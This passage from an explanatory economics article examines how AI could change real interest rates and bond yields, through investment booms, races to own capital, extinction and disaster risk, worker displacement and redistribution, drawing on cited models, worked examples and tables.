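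Suppose one more unit of capital would add 16% of its cost to output each year. With a markup of 10%, depreciation of 7%, a tax rate of 25% and Rachel's premium of 4.5 points, the safe rate is only 1.2%. If AI raised this marginal product by one percentage point and the premium stayed the same, the safe rate would rise by about 0.7 points. But if investors also came to see capital as riskier and the premium widened by the same amount, the safe rate wouldn't change.

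Investors demand a risk premium because capital tends to earn most in futures where people are well off and the stochastic discount factor M is low. AI could raise this premium, because profits from AI may be enormous in a boom and small otherwise.

The return that bonds must compete with also depends on how quickly firms can build. If chips and power connections are scarce, firms can't add capital fast enough to meet demand, and the price of existing capital rises. A data centre that cost 100 to build and earns 20 a year after depreciation returns 20% to the firm that built it, but only 10% to an investor who buys it for 200. The original owner has taken part of the gain through the higher price, so bonds don't need to offer 20% to attract that investor. *From Servers to Rates*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Melina and Villa, 2025), estimates from US data that adjustment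 costs, the extra costs of adding capital quickly, are more than twice as large for computing equipment and software as for other investment.

### Two estimates of the effect on r*

Rachel's model treats the advanced economies as a single market in which households save for retirement and firms and governments use the savings. The natural rate (r*) is the interest rate at which the supply of savings equals the demand for them. Without the effects of AI, the model's estimate of r* is about 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of 0 to 1.2%, and it declines slowly afterwards.

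In the AI scenario, productivity growth is 0.75 percentage points higher for a decade and 0.25 points higher after that. Markups rise by two percentage points, and labour's share of income falls by up to 1.1 points as AI takes over more tasks. These changes raise r* by a little over one percentage point over several years. Rachel concludes that changes in expected growth are an important driver of r*, so the estimate reflects more than investment demand. The scenario also assumes far less than explosive growth. A one-point fall in the risk premium, which Rachel links to fear of inflation, has about the same effect on r* as the AI scenario and works faster. Investors forecasting yields therefore need a view on the premium as well as on AI.

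Melina and Villa concentrate on investment itself. They estimated a model of the US economy on quarterly data from 1980 to mid-2024, treating servers, software and network equipment as a separate kind of capital. The most important parameter in the model is the elasticity of substitution between this computing capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. Computing capital mainly complements labour if the elasticity is below one and mainly replaces it if the elasticity is above one. The historical estimate is 1.51, which means moderate replacement, although the margin of error includes one.

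Since AI may work differently from older software, they also tried values of 0.5 and 3. They combined each value with two paths for computing investment, which was a little over 4% of GDP in 2024. The table gives the average effect on the natural rate over five years, in percentage points.

| Computing investment in 2029 | As in the past (1.51) | AI complements labour (0.5) | AI replaces labour (3) |
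|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of GDP | +0.01 | +0.37 | −0.02 |
| 5.0% of GDP | +0.02 | +0.73 | −0.03 |

When AI complements labour, firms need more workers to run the new equipment, so wages, consumption and the natural rate all rise. When AI replaces labour, households at first spend less and save more to take advantage of high future returns, so the natural rate dips before it recovers.

The gap between +0.73 and −0.03 overstates the importance of complementarity. Melina and Villa fixed the path of investment and calculated how large an improvement in technology would produce it. Firms that need extra workers for every new server are slower to invest, so they need a much bigger improvement to reach the same level of spending, and this accounts for much of the 0.73. When Melina and Villa instead gave all three economies the same improvement, the natural rate stayed at or slightly above its normal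 level where AI complemented labour. Where AI replaced labour, the rate first fell by about 0.1 points and later rebounded more strongly than in the other cases.

That rebound helps to reconcile the model with the earlier example, in which replacing labour gave the highest interest rate. The example described where an economy ends up once AI can do everything, while Melina and Villa describe the first five years of an investment boom in which AI does only part of the work and is costly to install. They also leave out any direct effect of AI on overall productivity, and including it would probably have raised their figures.

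### What technology firms' spending implies

The investment boom has since exceeded the scenario Melina and Villa called ambitious. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. Between 2024 and 2026, it is forecast to rise by 1.6 percentage points, from 0.8% to 2.4% of US GDP. In the ambitious scenario, all US computing investment rose by less than one point by 2029. The two measures differ, since the five firms also build abroad and spend some of the money on buildings and warehouses, but the gap is large.

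Wachter and Wachter use the firm's condition in reverse. If firms invest until the marginal product of capital equals their required return plus depreciation, Wachter and Wachter can infer from firms' spending how productive they believe the capital to be. AI hardware lasts about four years, so they assume that a quarter of the capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it. That implies a capital stock of $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which is enough, after replacement, to multiply the stock by about 2.7. In the model, the amount of capital that firms want rises in proportion to productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has also risen by a factor of about 2.7.

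Capital that depreciates this quickly must earn a high gross return to be worth buying. In the example of full automation, the first unit of AI capital earned 23% a year, which would not cover depreciation of 25%. The net return on AI capital can therefore depend as much on how long the chips last as on what they can do.

The firms could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which far exceeded what customers turned out to need. They also raise the possibility of a race in which each firm invests as though it will win most of the market. When they repeated the calculation for each firm, assuming it expected to be the only survivor, the implied gain ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. While it lasts, a mistaken boom has the same effect on interest rates as a justified one, because the firms compete for the same savings.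 Rates would fall again once the firms discovered their mistake.

To estimate how productivity affects interest rates, the paper assumes that more productivity jumps of the same size may follow. It assigns a 50% chance to a jump in each of 2029 and 2030 and a 4% chance in every later year, which it infers from share prices. The returns depend on risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike uncertainty about their future consumption. The equity premium is the expected return of stocks minus that of safe bonds. Figures in the table are annual percentages, except for risk aversion.

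| Risk aversion | Safe rate, no AI | Safe rate, AI sector 8% of output | Safe rate, AI sector nearly all output | Equity premium, no AI | Equity premium, AI sector nearly all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 4.11 | 5.85 | 0.12 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 0.39 | 3.53 |
| 6 | 3.10 | 3.26 | 3.18 | 0.92 | 4.51 |

With risk aversion of 3, the expected return on stocks rises by about 3.7 points once AI dominates the economy, but the safe rate rises by only half a point. The other 3.2 points are a larger premium for bearing risk. Investors want this premium because stocks pay off well if there is a jump in the economy, when everyone is richer anyway. Uncertainty about whether the jump will come also increases demand for safe assets, which holds down the bond yield.

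These figures don't measure the effect of the investment boom. When Wachter and Wachter model the firms' spending, they assume that investors around the world will supply any amount of capital at a fixed required return, so the boom cannot raise interest rates. They calculate the safe rate separately, from assumptions about consumption. They say even the higher figures understate the full effect, because consumption would keep catching up for years after each jump.

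Economists at the Minneapolis Fed doubt that the AI boom has put much upward pressure on interest rates. Alisdair McKay points out that total US investment has not risen, and that data centres may be drawing in funds that would otherwise have gone into housing. Cristina Arellano adds that technology is about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and that the natural rate of interest follows consumption more closely.

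McKay's observation fits at least two explanations. If the supply of savings hardly responds to the interest rate, stronger demand from AI firms raises the rate until other borrowers drop out, and total investment stays flat. This would be the investment argument as Barr described it. But if housebuilding was weak for other reasons, such as the Fed's fight against inflation, AI firms may have used savings that other borrowers didn't want, with little effect on rates.

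### A race to own capital before automation

By far the largest effect on interest rates comes from a model in which people invest to secure a share of what AI will earn. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, starts from the fact that when a machine takes over a job, the wages go to whoever controls the machine. If control depends on how much wealth people hold when automation arrives, everyone has a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

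In the model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but each household's share of it now depends on its capital relative to the average, raised to a power λ (lambda). If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour and its wages. Higher values bring the outcome closer to winner-takes-all.

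Maresca took the probabilities of transformative AI arriving from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast puts more weight on the next few years than Cotra's does. The table gives the interest rates in the first year, before transformative AI arrives.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
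|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Expected growth alone raises the 30-year rate but leaves the one-year rate at about 3%, since transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. The race raises both rates. If the 30-year yield rose from 3% to 12.47%, a 30-year zero-coupon bond would lose 93% of its value.

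It seems odd at first that a rush to save should raise interest rates, because a larger supply of savings normally lowers them. The explanation is that savers in the model want capital, and only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Someone who buys a machine gets its rental income and a better position if AI arrives. Someone who buys a bond gets only interest. For anyone to be willing to hold the bond, its rate must make up the difference, which comes to roughly

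bond rate − rental rate of capital = p × λ × V/k

where p is the probability that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital and V is the value of its share of all future AI wages. Suppose p is 2%, λ is 1 and those wages are worth four times the household's capital. The bond must then pay eight percentage points more than the capital earns in rent. If it paid less, households would try to borrow without limit to buy more capital.

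The saver's condition from the previous section still holds for bonds. Households in the race save about 80% of output at the start, which leaves them very little to spend. An extra unit of consumption is therefore worth a great deal to them, and they would lend it only at a very high rate. Their saving also adds to the capital stock, which lowers capital's marginal product and its rental rate while the interest rate stays high. Investors accept low earnings on capital because of the stake that comes with it.

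Because the households are identical and all save more, each ends up with the same share of AI labour as before, after years of needlessly low consumption. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Without the race for AI labour, households would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years by running down the capital stock.

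Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation would moderate them. The predicted rise in interest rates is also uncertain, because it assumes that owning bonds doesn't increase a household's share of AI labour. If that share depended on all of a household's wealth, bonds would carry the same advantage as capital and would no longer need to pay more. The bond rate would then equal the rental rate on capital, and competition for wealth would lower both.

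The model also fixes the price of capital, so a household can always turn one unit of output into one unit of capital, however many others do the same. In reality, people who want a stake in AI buy shares in the companies that own it, which makes those shares more expensive. Higher share prices would reduce the advantage of acquiring capital without forcing anyone to cut spending by four-fifths, so interest rates would rise by less than in the model. Real yields of around 3% in December 2026 are far below every rate in Maresca's table for scenarios with a race, so at most a weak version of the race could be affecting bond prices today.

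## Extinction risk as a discount rate

AI would raise interest rates if it sped up growth or increased returns on capital. Fear of extinction would raise rates even if AI did neither, because people who may not live to use their savings have less reason to save.

### From a hazard to an interest rate

The extinction hazard, h, is the probability per year that humanity dies out. Someone who saves today benefits next year only if she is still alive, which has probability 1 − h. Her Euler equation becomes

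u′(C₀) = β (1 − h) (1 + r) u′(C₁)

Impatience and danger enter only as the product β(1 − h). A saver who gives next year 1% less weight because she is impatient therefore makes the same choices as one who gives it 1% less weight because she may be dead. (The November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues uses the symbol δ for both the probability of death and the probability of survival. Its equation is right only if δ means survival.) Taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule with one more term:

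r = ρ + h + g/σ

With ρ at 1%, growth at 2% and σ at 1, the real interest rate is 3% if there is no extinction risk and about 4% if the risk is 1% a year.

The hazard adds to the rate one for one whatever the value of σ, so the long dispute about σ doesn't affect this part of the formula. Chow and colleagues note that the hazard raises the rate even where the link between growth and the rate fails, for instance if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's.

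For a zero-coupon bond, the hazard multiplies the price by the probability that humanity survives until the bond matures. At 1% a year, that probability is 74% over thirty years, so the price of a 30-year bond falls by 26%, from 41.2 cents to 30.5 cents. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median response from machine-learning researchers was a 10% chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. The effect on yields depends on when the danger comes, as the table shows for a 10% chance of extinction.

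| When the 10% risk falls | Price of a 10-year zero | 10-year yield | Price of a 30-year zero | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | −10% | +1.05 points | −10% | +0.35 points |
| Evenly over thirty years | −3.5% | +0.35 points | −10% | +0.35 points |
| Between years ten and thirty | none | none | −10% | +0.35 points |

These numbers are small compared with those for explosive growth. With σ at 1, a 10% risk of extinction over thirty years raises the 30-year yield by the same amount as an extra 0.35 percentage points of annual growth. The extinction hazard would have to be about 28% a year to match the effect of 30% annual growth.

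The effect is small because a bond's price depends on how much people would value extra consumption if they were alive, not on how much they value being alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Yet a 1% risk of extinction in the coming year would lower the price of every bond that matures after that year by only 1%.

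That value does matter for deciding how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, the question Charles Jones asked in his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*. His answer depends heavily on how fast marginal utility falls, since people who gain little from more wealth have little reason to risk their lives for it. The hazard also acts as a discount rate in that choice. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that it reduces the weight people give to everything that comes later, including the gains from growth and any further dangers.

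A full one-point rise in the rate would also take time. Chow and colleagues assume for simplicity that consumption stays on its old path, but households that feared extinction would spend more and invest less. The capital stock can't shrink overnight, so in the earlier example, where capital earned 3% after depreciation, the short-term rate would stay near 3% at first. It would reach 4% only once the economy had about 13% less capital than it otherwise would. Long yields would rise sooner because investors would expect higher short rates, but the 30-year zero would initially lose less than 26%. In the fully automated economy, where the return on capital is fixed, a 1% hazard would leave the interest rate unchanged and, with σ at 1, lower consumption growth by one percentage point.

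### The return for survivors and the average return

An investor who buys the 30-year zero at 30.5 cents, after the market has priced in the hazard, earns 4.04% a year if humanity survives. Each dollar grows to $3.28, compared with $2.43 if there had been no danger. But the chance of collecting is only 74%, so the expected payoff is also $2.43. With extinction counted as a total loss, the expected return is therefore still 3% a year. If the short-term rate is slow to reflect the danger, as it would be while the capital stock adjusts, the expected return is below 3% for some years.

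A bond with the same risk of its issuer defaulting and paying nothing would have the same promised and average returns as this one. The difference is that a default would leave the bondholder poorer, whereas extinction would kill her. Someone planning her retirement can reasonably use the 4.04%, since she will need the money only in futures where she receives it. An economist comparing the bond's current price with its price before the scare should treat the extra return as compensation for risk.

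People who already own the bond lose money as soon as other investors become frightened, but they get it back if the fear turns out to be groundless. If investors price in a 1% hazard and decide a year later that the danger has passed, the price rises from 30.5 cents to 42.4 cents, a 39% return.

Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make the return on both stocks and bonds −100%, so the risk of extinction cannot explain why stocks have historically earned more than bonds.

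### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Andrews and Farboodi separate extinction from disasters that kill some people or ruin the economy. Such disasters affect safe bonds differently from extinction because survivors still want to consume. Robert Barro showed in 2006 that the risk of rare disasters, such as world wars and depressions, could account for both the high average return on stocks and the low return on safe bonds. Stocks do badly in a disaster, but a safe bond keeps paying when people are poor and value the money most. Investors accept a lower yield in exchange for that protection.

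The stochastic discount factor determines the size of the effect. If consumption falls by 40% and σ is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much as before. If σ is 0.5, it is worth 2.8 times as much. The table shows the change in the real rate, in percentage points, when each event has a 1% chance of happening every year. The changes in consumption are permanent.

| Event | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
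|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Consumption falls by 40% and the bond pays in full | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Consumption falls by 40% and the bond loses half its value | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Consumption falls by 40% and the bond pays nothing | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Consumption becomes ten times as high | +0.9 | +1.0 |

The last row is close to what Andrews and Farboodi call a post-scarcity society, in which people can consume as much as they like and an extra unit of consumption is worth nothing. A bond's payments would be worthless in that future, just as they would be after extinction, so a rise in yields alone cannot show which one investors expect.

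Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone probably also thinks it could do serious damage short of that, for example through a war or an engineered pandemic. If she sees a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 40%, the real rate in her world is 0.3 points lower than if neither danger existed, even with σ at 1. General alarm about AI could therefore lower yields. (Andrew Chen has used a similar argument about disasters to explain high share prices for AI companies.)

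Some AI researchers also worry about disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The 2022 survey combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question, so its 10% can't be read as a forecast of either one. How disempowerment would affect bonds depends on whether owning one would still make a difference to its owner. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, only the date after which people's wellbeing no longer depends on their assets matters. The prospect of AI systems seizing all property, or looking after everyone equally well regardless of wealth, would therefore raise yields just as the prospect of extinction does. But if AI systems took over the economy, left property rights alone and pushed wages towards zero, a safe bond might be one of the few sources of income people had left, and that prospect would lower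 yields.

### Do people save less when they expect shorter lives?

Chow and colleagues looked for studies of how extinction risk affects real interest rates and found essentially none. One obstacle is that nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed over time. They think the best substitute is evidence on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes, and cite several such studies.

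Two of the studies are from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the fact that a new AIDS therapy reached different places at different times. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and co-authors (2020) ran an experiment with people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those who received accurate information later invested more in farming and livestock. Both changes in expectations came from outside the household, so the studies are good evidence that longer expected lives caused the increases in saving and investment.

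Other studies measure how life expectancy affects education. This is a less direct guide to bonds, because someone who expects to die young might skip college but still save for her children, who can inherit her bonds but not her degree. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each extra year of life expectancy increased schooling by 3%.

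Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that Americans who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less money. This is a correlation, though it held after they controlled for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

Extinction risk may reduce saving more than an individual's risk of early death does, because extinction also takes away the heirs a dying parent would still save for. It may also reduce saving less, because people can see their own illness in a way that they can't see a hazard from AI. The effects on a whole economy can also differ from those on one household. *Fiscal Demographic Reversal* (Miyamoto and Shinohara, 2026) models what happens when everyone lives longer. People save more for retirement, which lowers the interest rate, but they also leave fewer accidental bequests to the young, who would have saved part of the money. When public debt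 is high enough, the loss of bequests eventually outweighs the extra retirement saving, and longer lives raise the rate.

The closest historical parallel to a shared fear of extinction is the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) proposed that this threat had shortened Americans' time horizons and made them less willing to put off consumption, and tested the idea by adding measures of the threat to a standard equation for saving. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s and found that private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely.

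*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of individual Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less in future. The effect remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues (2023) report some of these results with the sign reversed, but Slemrod and Russett both report in their own summaries that fear went with less saving.

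The estimated effect across countries is so large that it is hard to believe. According to Slemrod, where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher, the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the 10% means ten percentage points, that drop should have raised American saving by more than nine points of income, but saving did not rise by anything close to that. With only nineteen countries in the sample, some other difference between them could easily have produced the correlation.

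Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, so the risk of one could in theory have made people save more as a precaution. They saved less, which suggests that they expected either to die or to lose their savings along with everything else. If they expected to lose their savings, the effect on bonds would be like the one in the fourth row of the table above.

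### Whether anyone would act on the fear

A common objection is that people should assume that humanity will survive and save as usual, because if it dies out, nothing they did with their money will have mattered.

This reasoning is correct for choices whose benefits come only after the danger has passed. Suppose a woman sees a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a year, and she can borrow $10,000 now if she repays $15,000 in two years. Leaving the money in the bank would gain her nothing if humanity dies out and lose her $5,000 if it survives, so she should turn down the loan. If she instead spends it on an operation that ends her back pain this month, she gets the relief either way but repays the loan only if humanity survives. The survival probability multiplies only the future side of the Euler equation because people enjoy today's spending whatever happens later.

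A more serious objection is that most people would gain so little by changing their plans that many wouldn't bother. Consider a 40-year-old who has enough to spend $50,000 a year for forty years, with no interest, no impatience and σ at 1. If she learns that the world has a 10% chance of ending in ten years, her best plan is to spend about $54,100 a year for the first ten years and $48,600 a year after that. The change is worth only as much to her as an extra $50 or so a year. Even if the chance were 50%, and she spent $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $40,000 after that, she would gain only as much as if she spent about 6% more in every year she was alive.

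But small changes in spending don't imply a small change in the interest rate. The Ramsey rule can be rearranged to show how fast people want their consumption to grow:

g = σ (r − ρ − h)

The interest rate and the hazard enter this equation in the same way. If σ is 0.1, a 1% hazard makes people want to lower their consumption growth by only a tenth of a point, but the interest rate still has to rise by a full point to offset this, because people respond just as weakly to interest rates. The effect would be weaker if people responded less to extinction risk than to an equal change in the interest rate. That seems likely, because households can read the interest rate on a mortgage offer but have no comparable figure for the extinction hazard. If people acted on only a quarter of the hazard, the real rate would rise by a quarter of a point for each 1% of risk.

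People who take the danger seriously might also spend their money on preventing it. Jones estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk comes within the next two decades and the spending is effective enough. This would affect interest rates much as a spending spree would, since money spent on safety research isn't available to lend. The effect would shrink only if the research reduced the danger.

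Forward-looking markets can make up for households that ignore faster growth, but they are less likely to make up for those that ignore extinction risk. A trader who bets that faster growth will raise interest rates can collect when the growth arrives, but one who bets on extinction risk profits only if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe. She may also lose her job if it never comes.

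The same problem makes a calm market hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues cite Burdekin and Siklos's study of share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which concluded that "markets assigned a very small risk" to nuclear weapons being used. Investors may have thought nuclear war unlikely, or they may have seen no point in selling shares to prepare for a war they didn't expect to survive.

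## Reasons faster growth could leave real rates flat or lower them

Investors could expect AI to speed up growth and still accept a low yield on safe bonds. In the Ramsey rule, growth raises the real rate because people who expect to be richer value extra future consumption less. This may not hold if people fear ending up poorer while the economy booms, or if they want to keep saving however rich they become.

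### Uncertainty about growth

Suppose a woman consumes 100 units this year and has even odds of consuming 80 or 120 next year, so her expected consumption is unchanged. With σ at 1, an extra unit next year is worth about 4% more to her than if she were sure of consuming 100, because she would value it much more in the poor year. This motive for precautionary saving makes her willing to lend at a real rate about four percentage points lower.

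When growth follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains one term. Chow and colleagues write it as

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here g is the average of log growth and Var is the variance of log growth. If expected growth rises by Δg, the variance must rise by 2σΔg to keep the real rate unchanged. With σ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 4% requires extra variance of 0.04, the square of a 20-percentage-point standard deviation. Consumption would then have about a one-in-six chance of falling by 15% or more in any given year. Total consumption in rich countries rarely swings that much, even in bad decades.

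Doubt about the lasting growth rate is far more powerful, because the error compounds. If growth turns out one point lower than expected, consumption is 1% lower after a year and about 26% lower after thirty. For a bond that matures in n years, when s is the standard deviation of investors' beliefs about average growth over that time, the yield is

y = ρ + g/σ − n s²/(2σ²)

The table gives the standard deviation of growth, in percentage points, that would exactly cancel the effect of a rise in expected growth on real rates, assuming investors were previously certain about growth.

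| Source of uncertainty | Rise in expected growth | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's growth, independently | 2% to 4% | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| Each year's growth, independently | 2% to 30% | 53 | 75 | 106 |
| Average growth over thirty years | 2% to 4% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Average growth over thirty years | 2% to 30% | 9.7 | 13.7 | 19.3 |

In this example, half of the bond's value comes from the one-in-seven chance that people consume less in thirty years than they do today. That chance is part of a bell-curve forecast of 4% growth, give or take 3.7 points, which doesn't sound outlandish for a world with advanced AI.

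If investors are unsure only about how good things will get, the real rate still rises. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, if they see even odds of 2% or 6% growth for thirty years, the 30-year real yield is about 4.4%. That is below the 5% they would require if they were sure of 4% growth, but well above the 3% they would require if they were sure of 2%. The rise can be very small, though. If investors see a 10% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expect 2%, their average growth forecast rises by 2.8 points but the 30-year yield rises by only 0.35 points. Because the boom has only a 10% chance of happening, it can reduce the bond's value today by at most a tenth, even if it would make the bond's payment worthless to its owner.

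Because of the maturity term in the formula, uncertainty about lasting growth should lower long yields more than short ones. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this pattern around AI model releases, using forward yields, the rates that today's bond prices imply for future periods. Forward yields fell by similar amounts across distant maturities, so they concluded that changes in uncertainty had played very little part.

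Uncertainty can also hold back investment. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2007 model by Raj Chetty in which good news about future productivity leads firms to wait before committing money they can't get back. A company that expects much better chips in two years may put off building its data centre and so borrow less today. So far, though, the big technology firms have spent more each year.

For households, the uncertainty is mostly about jobs. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an article by the large bond manager PIMCO, suggests that people at risk of losing their jobs to AI may save more and buy assets they consider safe. It concludes that AI may lower neutral rates over the medium term even if it raises long-run growth.

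A survey by the Boston Fed (2026) gives little support to the idea that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI will save more. In both 2024 and 2025, workers with this fear were more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall over the next twelve months. This is weak evidence against precautionary saving, because workers with tight budgets may both fear for their jobs and have less to save. The survey also counted saving separately from investing, so workers who planned to move money from a deposit account into shares could have reported that they expected their saving rate to fall.

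### When the people who buy bonds miss the boom

Total consumption can grow quickly while many people's consumption falls. The Euler equation holds for each person who is free to buy or sell bonds, so the relevant growth rate is the one she expects for her own consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, someone who expects to consume 1% less each year will hold a bond that pays a real rate of zero.

In Maresca's 2026 model, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall at all maturities, but only modestly, even when AI spreads quickly.

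In Maresca's model, some people own risky assets and gain from AI, while others live on their wages and cannot access the markets for those assets. The Breakdown's newsletter article *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the paper's explanation that these workers "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can buy only safe assets, so their savings push down the safe rate.

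Suppose workers in such an economy initially account for 60% of consumption, and their consumption shrinks by 1% a year while the total grows by 11%. After ten years, their share would be down to 19%.

A near-zero safe rate can coexist with a very high expected return on shares if the risk deters owners of capital from borrowing from workers to buy more shares. The larger the equity premium, the more strongly that risk must deter them. Suppose an owner with σ at 1 and ρ at 1% holds everything in shares. If her consumption typically grows by 9% a year with a standard deviation of 45 points, the variance formula gives a safe rate of about zero, and she requires about 20 points more from shares. These numbers are illustrative and are not Maresca's. If owners faced much less risk than this and could borrow freely, their borrowing would push the safe rate up.

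The result depends most on workers being unable to buy risky assets. If they could buy shares, they would receive part of the gains and need bonds less. Taxes and transfers could have the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi mention a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for the public to own half of the big AI companies. In a model like Maresca's, such a policy would probably raise bond yields, because workers would no longer expect to be poor. The mechanism would also fail if AI made workers more valuable, as in the version of Melina and Villa's model where computing capital complements labour.

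### Why Maresca's two models give opposite answers

Maresca found one-year rates of 10% to 16% in the earlier model, where households race to own capital. The Breakdown quotes Maresca as writing that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

People in both models save because they fear that AI will take over their wages. In the 2025 model, anyone can buy capital, which brings a stake in AI labour, so bonds have to pay far more to attract buyers. In the 2026 model, the savers with this fear can't buy capital, so they are willing to hold bonds that pay almost nothing.

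The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether people who expect to lose wages to AI can invest in it. The models also use different growth rates after AI arrives, 30% in the first and 11% in the second, which would account for part of the gap in long-term rates. But growth can't explain the high one-year rates in the earlier model, which come from the race.

Real workers are somewhere in between, since many own shares through a pension but seldom enough to replace their wages. Wider share ownership would move some of their savings out of bonds and raise the safe rate, but the rate could reach 16% only if control of AI labour also depended on owning shares.

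### Bonds as insurance against displacement

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) finds that AI can leave households poorer even when they can invest in the stock market. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that may come in any year. Households can buy shares of listed AI companies, but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that don't exist yet, so the public market offsets only part of their loss. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface, specification and tests, and AI agents produced nearly all the rest.

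In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. Listed AI shares pay off when this happens, so investors bid up their price as insurance. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

Chen uses the model to explain share prices, but the same discount factor prices a safe bond, which also pays out when the household most needs money. Risk aversion in the model is 4 (equivalent to a σ of 0.25), so an extra unit of consumption is worth 3.2 times as much after consumption falls by 25%. The next table applies this to a singularity with a 0.5% chance of happening each year, with changes in percentage points.

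| If the singularity comes | Household's consumption | Change in the safe real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises by 50% and the household's share halves | Falls by 25% | −1.1 |
| The same, but one singularity in five kills everyone | Falls by 25% for survivors | −0.8 |
| Output rises tenfold and the household keeps a twentieth of its share | Falls by 50% | −7.2 |
| The same, with a 30% tax on AI owners that pays for transfers | Rises to 3.5 times its old level | +0.5 |

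The changes in the safe rate are a better guide than its level, because Chen's parameters give a rate of about 12% even without AI, far above what investors earn on real bonds. This suggests that a risk aversion of 4 makes the model's households too sensitive to changes in their consumption.

In Chen's model, the safe rate depends more on redistribution than on the technology. A 0.5% chance of the same singularity lowers the safe rate by more than seven percentage points without transfers and raises it by half a point with them. Although Chen assumes that over a quarter of the tax revenue is wasted, the transfers still make the household much richer than before, because output rises tenfold and there is far more to tax. Investors who agree about when AI will arrive could therefore disagree about bonds because they expect different tax policies.

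Displacement lowers the rate only if the household ends up poorer in absolute terms. When output rises by 50%, a household that loses a third of its share consumes as much as before, so the prospect doesn't change what it will pay for a bond. If it loses less than a third, it ends up better off and the rate rises. Chen's mechanism is therefore a version of the disaster argument in which most households become much poorer while total output rises sharply. It would also explain why bond prices and AI share prices might rise together.

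### A savings glut

Safe rates could fall even if nobody became poorer, as long as the gains went to people who save most of what they receive. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy with workers, who spend their wages and own no assets, and capitalists, who own all the assets and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys.

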